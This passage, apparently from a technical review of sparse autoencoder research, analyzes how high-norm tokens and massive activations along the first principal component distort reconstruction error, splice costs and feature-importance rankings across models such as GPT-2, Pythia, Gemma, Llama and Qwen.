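| Gemma-2-2B | 0.2085 | 0.2068 | 0.2060 | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.3233 | 0.2018 | 0.2011 | 99% |

Most of the improvement therefore remains at an equal budget. The differences in the first three models are small but larger than the variation between seeds, which was at most 0.0003. A different control, used on the vision transformer DINOv2, removed and restored a random direction instead of PC1. Content FVU was 0.344 with the random direction, 0.343 without any bypass and 0.333 with PC1 bypass, so the extra coefficient alone did not reduce the error.

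#### Why high-norm tokens use so many features

The likely source of the gain is the set of features that untreated SAEs spend on PC1. As reported earlier, about 63 of the 64 active features on a high-norm token point partly along PC1. Delisle and Tan show with a small construction why TopK allows this. Suppose the SAE has to rebuild the vector $a\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ has length one and $a$ is positive. One feature pointing along $\mathbf{v}$ is enough. But two features that lean away from $\mathbf{v}$ by the same angle $\theta$, on opposite sides, work equally well:

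$$\mathbf{d}_\pm = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\mathbf{d}_+ + \mathbf{d}_-) = a\mathbf{v}.$$

Their components along $\mathbf{u}$ cancel. Since $\theta$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are arbitrary, there are infinitely many perfect solutions. The coefficients add up to $a/\cos\theta$, more than the $a$ a single feature would need, but TopK does not penalize the excess and allows a high-norm token 64 active features.

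When bypass freed those places, the squared error outside PC1 fell by 57 percent on high-norm tokens and 1.9 percent on ordinary tokens in GPT-2, by 61 and 0.8 percent in Pythia-1.4B, and by 88 and 15 percent in Qwen. Two thirds of Qwen's total gain comes from the 1.9 percent of tokens with high norms, so its overall reduction of 33.9 percent overstates the improvement on ordinary tokens.

The sizes of the gains on ordinary tokens agree with the explanation. In the GPT-2 experiments with $k$ = 32, 64 and 128 active features, content FVU fell roughly in proportion to $k^{-0.3}$ or $k^{-0.4}$. The same power law predicts the improvement from bypass if features partly along PC1 contribute nothing else on ordinary tokens and bypass frees them all to represent other content.

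| Model | Active features partly along PC1, ordinary tokens | Predicted fall in error | Measured fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1.4–1.8% | 1.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.3 | 0.6–0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26.9 | 15–19% | 15% |

This check is rough because it applies a rate measured in GPT-2 to two other models. Two further experiments show that the number of such features is an imperfect measure of waste. Delisle and Tan initialized one feature of a GPT-2 dictionary exactly along PC1. The median number of features partly along PC1 then fell from 65 to one, but content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165. The number of features that still fired also fell, from 2,864 to 2,106.

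In the other experiment, they added a small penalty on coefficient size to the training loss for the GPT-2 dictionaries, which increases the loss from using features that point partly along PC1. The number of these features rose from 65 to about 1,300, yet content FVU improved slightly, from 0.1394 to 0.1387. Evidently, a feature that points only slightly toward PC1 can still describe content. The penalty also made the dictionaries more consistent across seeds. Of the 50 features with the greatest effect on the model's loss, the share with a close match in a dictionary trained from another seed rose from 6 to 95 percent. Bypass raised this share to about 70 percent in GPT-2 and above 95 percent in Qwen.

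#### Other designs and other tests

Bypass may matter more for SAEs that do not fix the number of active features. In a JumpReLU SAE on GPT-2, which learns its thresholds, bypass reduced content FVU from 0.163 to 0.120, a drop of 27 percent. The average number of active features rose from 57 to 68, but by the power law above, that increase would reduce FVU by only 5 to 7 percent. Crosscoders, which use one set of features to reconstruct two activation vectors, improved by 21 to 31 percent on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, while a single-vector SAE on that model improved by only 1.6 percent. However, the crosscoders with bypass had two extra coefficients, and Delisle and Tan give no content scores for the random-direction control.

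Bypass improved reconstruction, but it changed the average accuracy of Delisle and Tan's probes by less than one percentage point in every model. They trained these probes on 20 features to classify sentiment, news topics and emotions. Removing PC1 from the raw activations changed accuracy even less, so that direction contains almost no information useful for these tasks. When the probes used a single feature, the effect of bypass ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.8. The gain of nearly 15 points that *Size Doesn't Matter* reports in Qwen3-8B therefore probably comes more from differences in norm among ordinary tokens, or from the encoder's other changes, than from the few tokens that dominate FVU.

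## Interventions: what the language model loses when large activations are altered

The probes found almost no information about sentiment, topics or emotions along PC1, but the language model may still need that direction for its computation. A score can safely leave out the high-norm positions if the model predicts equally well with wrong vectors there, but if its predictions become much worse, leaving them out hides a serious fault in the dictionary. Researchers test this by changing the activations and measuring the model's loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.69 nats means that the typical probability has halved.

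### Replacing the coordinate along PC1

Delisle and Tan edited the middle layer of eight models and left everything outside PC1 alone. With $p_t$ as token $t$'s coordinate along PC1, measured from the mean activation, the edit is

$$\mathbf{x}_t' = \mathbf{x}_t + (c_t - p_t)\,\mathbf{v}_1.$$

In the first edit, $c_t$ is zero, so every token receives the overall mean. In the second, $c_t$ is the average coordinate of all tokens at the same position in their texts. The last column gives the share of the first edit's damage that the second avoids.

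| Model | Unedited loss | Overall mean | Mean for the same position | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 99% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 65% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 26% |
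| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 68% |

All eight models do worse with the overall mean, and Qwen-2.5-7B nearly stops working. Replacing the coordinate along a random direction changes the loss by at most 0.013 nats, but this is a weak control because activations vary so little along a random direction that the edit hardly changes them.

In the first four models, the rest of the network uses almost nothing from PC1 beyond the token's position. The coordinate along PC1 is close to one constant at the first position and another constant elsewhere. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B are also the models in which dropping the first position removed the dominant direction. Pythia and Qwen have high-norm tokens at other positions too, and those positions differ between texts, so the average for a position mixes high-norm and ordinary tokens and matches neither. In Qwen, high-norm tokens lie about 15,000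 units from the others. If 5 percent of texts had one at a given position, using the average would place the ordinary tokens there 750 units too far along PC1, about 11 times their typical spread. The remaining loss in Qwen therefore doesn't show that the large values carry information about the text.

Giving every token the overall mean has a similar flaw. It removes the signal from the high-norm tokens, but it also moves every ordinary token toward them, by about 0.7 times the spread among ordinary tokens in GPT-2 and about four times that spread in Qwen. This shift must cause some of the damage in the table. Giving every token the ordinary tokens' mean instead would separate the two effects.

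### Removing the large values at their source

Sun and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by editing only the massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, they set these few values to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the computation continue. Perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) rose enormously. When they set the values to their averages instead, perplexity hardly changed.

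Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models, with BOS included. They computed one set of averages for the first position and another for all later positions, using 100 samples from a different text collection. The table gives perplexity on WikiText and the rise in loss calculated from it.

| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Rise in loss, in nats | Set to average |
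|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 0.005 | 30.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.11 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 2.5 | 8.05 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 7.5 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.8 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 15.5 | 4.99 |

Substituting the averages works in every model here, including LLaMA-2-7B, whose massive activations are not limited to the first token. The averages replaced activations only at tokens that already had massive ones, so high-norm and ordinary tokens were never mixed. This supports the explanation given above for Qwen, although Owen and colleagues did not test a Qwen model.

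Removing the large activations destroys some models and leaves others almost unharmed. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models will fail. Failure is more common when the activations appear within a few early layers, stay constant, and vanish within a few late layers, but Gemma-7B fails without following that pattern.

Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the output of a single early feed-forward block, chosen from those that write most strongly along PC1. In Llama-3.1-8B the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91 nats, close to the 11.8 nats of random guessing over its vocabulary. In Qwen-2.5-7B it rose from 2.58 to 10.11, while in GPT-2 it fell slightly, from 3.93 to 3.91. The 8.3-nat rise in Llama is close to the 7.8 nats that Owen and colleagues' figures imply for a different intervention on a smaller Llama model, and both groups found almost no harm to GPT-2. Removing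 PC1 from either of two blocks in Gemma-2-2B did no harm, but Gemma's large values build up gradually over many layers, so one block contributes only a small part of them.

Putting the original PC1 coordinate back at the middle layer did not repair the damage. Llama's loss stayed at 10.82 and Qwen's at 10.38, because the layers in between had already run without the signal and passed on faulty results. An SAE inserted at the middle layer can't cause that harm, since the earlier layers run normally. Tests at the source therefore overstate the damage a bad reconstruction at the middle layer would do.

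It is unclear why replacing the PC1 coordinate at layer 6 raises GPT-2's loss by 0.80 nats when the model does not need the large value at its source. The layer-6 edit displaces ordinary tokens, which could explain part of the difference. The late blocks may also still write the values that normally cancel the large one, even though the edit has already removed it.

### Scaling the BOS activation

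An informal experiment on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 tested the link between massive activations and attention sinks. It raised and lowered the largest entry of the BOS vector by a small fixed step and measured how strongly later positions attended to BOS. In GPT-2, raising the entry increased attention to BOS for 99.9 percent of head-position pairs in layers 4 to 11, and lowering it had the opposite effect. The other two models showed the same trend.

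The experiment supports only limited conclusions because its main results come from one short prompt and it measured attention, not prediction loss. It also changed the value only slightly, which gives the local slope but does not predict the effect of removing the value entirely.

The edit also came after normalization, whereas an SAE's error enters the residual stream before it. Suppose one entry is 47 times the norm of the rest of the vector. Halving that entry before normalization lowers its normalized value by less than 0.1 percent, because the vector's norm falls almost as much as the entry does. The other entries double relative to it but remain small. A reconstruction can therefore get the norm of a massive activation badly wrong and change the next attention block's input very little, while an error in other directions passes through in proportion to its size relative to the vector.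 This is another reason to separate error along PC1 from error outside it.

### Splice costs

Splice cost is the rise in the model's loss when SAE reconstructions replace its activations at the chosen layer. It avoids FVU's weighting problem because it weights errors by their effect on predictions rather than by their squared length. Delisle and Tan measured it for their untreated dictionaries and those trained with PC1 bypass. The table compares the improvements in splice cost and content FVU.

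| Model | Splice cost, untreated | Splice cost, bypass | Fall in splice cost | Fall in content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% | 1.6% |
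| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% | 33.9% |

In several models, bypass reduces the loss increase from splicing much more than it reduces the content error. It also reduces error by a much larger proportion on high-norm tokens than on ordinary ones, so these models may be especially sensitive to errors on high-norm tokens. Llama-3.1-8B shows the opposite pattern.

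These figures come from one seed per model, and the bypass dictionaries have one extra coefficient. In a separate comparison with three seeds, the gain in GPT-2 disappeared. The loss with reconstructions was 4.114 for both kinds of dictionary, and 4.116 for bypass at an equal budget. Bypass still helped in the other three models of that comparison, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it lowered the loss from 2.505 to 2.465 at an equal budget. The benefit in Qwen is well supported, but more seeds are needed to confirm the smaller gains.

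Neither total FVU nor content FVU reliably predicts these losses. As noted earlier, total FVU fails for Qwen's whitened dictionary. In GPT-2, the whitened dictionary matches the equal-budget bypass dictionary on content FVU, but its loss is 0.02 nats higher, perhaps because of its extra error along PC1.

#### Dictionaries that never saw high-norm tokens

Norm filtering has a far larger effect. Replacing the untreated dictionary's reconstructions with those from a filtered dictionary raises the loss from 4.11 to 5.32 in GPT-2, from 3.04 to 3.77 in Gemma-2-2B, from 2.50 to 2.87 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.20 to 3.50 in Pythia-1.4B. The rise in GPT-2 is about 15 times the increase caused by splicing the untreated dictionary's reconstructions into the model.

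GPT-2's filtered dictionary reconstructs ordinary tokens slightly better than the untreated one does. The extra 1.2 nats must therefore come from the 1.4 percent of tokens that the filter removed from training. Delisle and Tan define splice cost without an exception for those tokens, so they appear to have replaced those tokens along with the rest. The result is a correct warning for anyone who wants to run the model on reconstructions alone, but it is a misleading measure of what the dictionary learned about ordinary text.

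An evaluator who wants the second measure has to let the excluded positions pass through unaltered. With $E$ as the set of excluded positions, the activations that continue through the model are

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \begin{cases} \mathbf{x}_t & \text{if } t \in E, \\ \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A wrong vector at the first position can still worsen later predictions even when that position is left out of the average loss, because every later position can attend to it. In FVU, by contrast, each token's error affects only its own term, so dropping the term removes the error. Code that passes one mask to both calculations must therefore use it to select terms for FVU and to restore activations for the splice test.

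If the first position is left unaltered, its prediction can't change, because it attends only to itself. Including that prediction in the average lowers the measured increase in loss from splicing by about 1.5 percent in texts of 69 predictions, the average length here. Running the test again with every position replaced shows how much the dictionary's errors at the excluded positions add to the loss.

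The set $E$ depends on the model and on how the text begins. *House of Cards* (2024) shows an example in which Mistral-7B has massive activations at the first period and none at the first token. When BOS is added at the start, they appear at BOS instead of the period. Without BOS, code that always protects position zero would preserve an ordinary vector and replace the one with massive activations. A norm cutoff applied to the original activations finds the right position in both cases.

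Owen and colleagues replaced massive activations with stored averages with almost no loss in model performance. A user of a filtered dictionary could therefore try storing one average vector for each kind of high-norm token and using it in place of the original. This would need its own test, because Owen and colleagues replaced only the few massive values and kept the rest of each vector.

### Rankings of important features

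The high-norm tokens also affect which features seem important. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to set its coefficient to zero everywhere in the reconstruction and record the rise in loss. Delisle and Tan ranked features this way and checked whether the top 50 recur in dictionaries trained from other seeds. They counted a feature as recurring if the other dictionary has a direction whose cosine with it is at least 0.7. Across ten GPT-2 dictionaries, 40 percent of all features recurred, but only 5.5 percent of the top 50 did. When Delisle and Tan excluded the loss at the first position from the ranking, 70 percent of the top 50 recurred in the same dictionaries.

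This change made the ranking ignore only the prediction at the first token, and the ablation still altered that token's vector. The original top features must therefore have ranked so high mainly because they worsened that one prediction in each text. In the main GPT-2 dictionaries, the top 50 features raise the loss by an average of 0.097 nats per prediction. With about 69 predictions in a text, the increase would be almost 7 nats if it all fell on the first. Part of the filtered dictionary's 1.2 nats could have the same source, in which case the loss on later predictions rises by less than that average. A splice test that reports the loss by position would show whether it does.

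The features at the top are mostly those that jointly rebuild PC1. In the two-feature construction from the previous section, where each feature leans away from PC1 by an angle $\theta$, removing one of the pair leaves a squared error outside PC1 of

$$\frac{a^2\tan^2\theta}{4}.$$

At 80 degrees this is eight times $a^2$, the squared length of the signal. Removing both features leaves an error of only $a^2$, all of it along PC1. A feature can therefore look indispensable because removing it leaves another feature with nothing to cancel it. Delisle and Tan's measurements agree with this account. Removing only the part of each top feature outside PC1 reproduced 97 percent of the summed damage in GPT-2 and 92 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, while removing only the part along PC1 reproduced 1 and 5 percent, respectively.

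However, setting a coefficient to zero is a harsh test. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active coefficient with another positive value that the same feature takes elsewhere, 83 percent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. Only 27.5 percent did in Pythia-1.4B, so this gentler ablation does not solve the problem in every model.

Users of an existing dictionary can exclude features with a squared PC1 cosine of at least 0.01 from the ranking. This raised recurrence among the top 50 features to 77.5 percent in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. In a test that edits five features to make the model switch between "is" and "are", features chosen from the original top 50 never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, while those chosen from the revised list worked in 9, 32 and 4 percent of cases, respectively.

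Features aligned with PC1 are not always products of the random seed. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens, mainly in *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The opposing pair of features mentioned earlier consistently reconstructs most of PC1, with a cosine above 0.75. The pair persists when the dictionary's size or sparsity changes, though the researchers could not readily interpret it. Near the end of the network, they also removed the directions of all these frequent features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no frequent features, which suggests that frequent features in general reflect structure in the activations and are not just a product of training.

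The two papers mostly describe different features. In GPT-2, the features that jointly reconstruct PC1 point only partly along it and fire together mainly on high-norm tokens. Delisle and Tan also found a few features that point almost entirely along PC1, and these recurred in every run. Their Gemma-2-2B dictionary has two such features, which is consistent with the pair in *Gemma Scope*. In Gemma-2-2B, 87 percent of the top 50 features recur without any correction.
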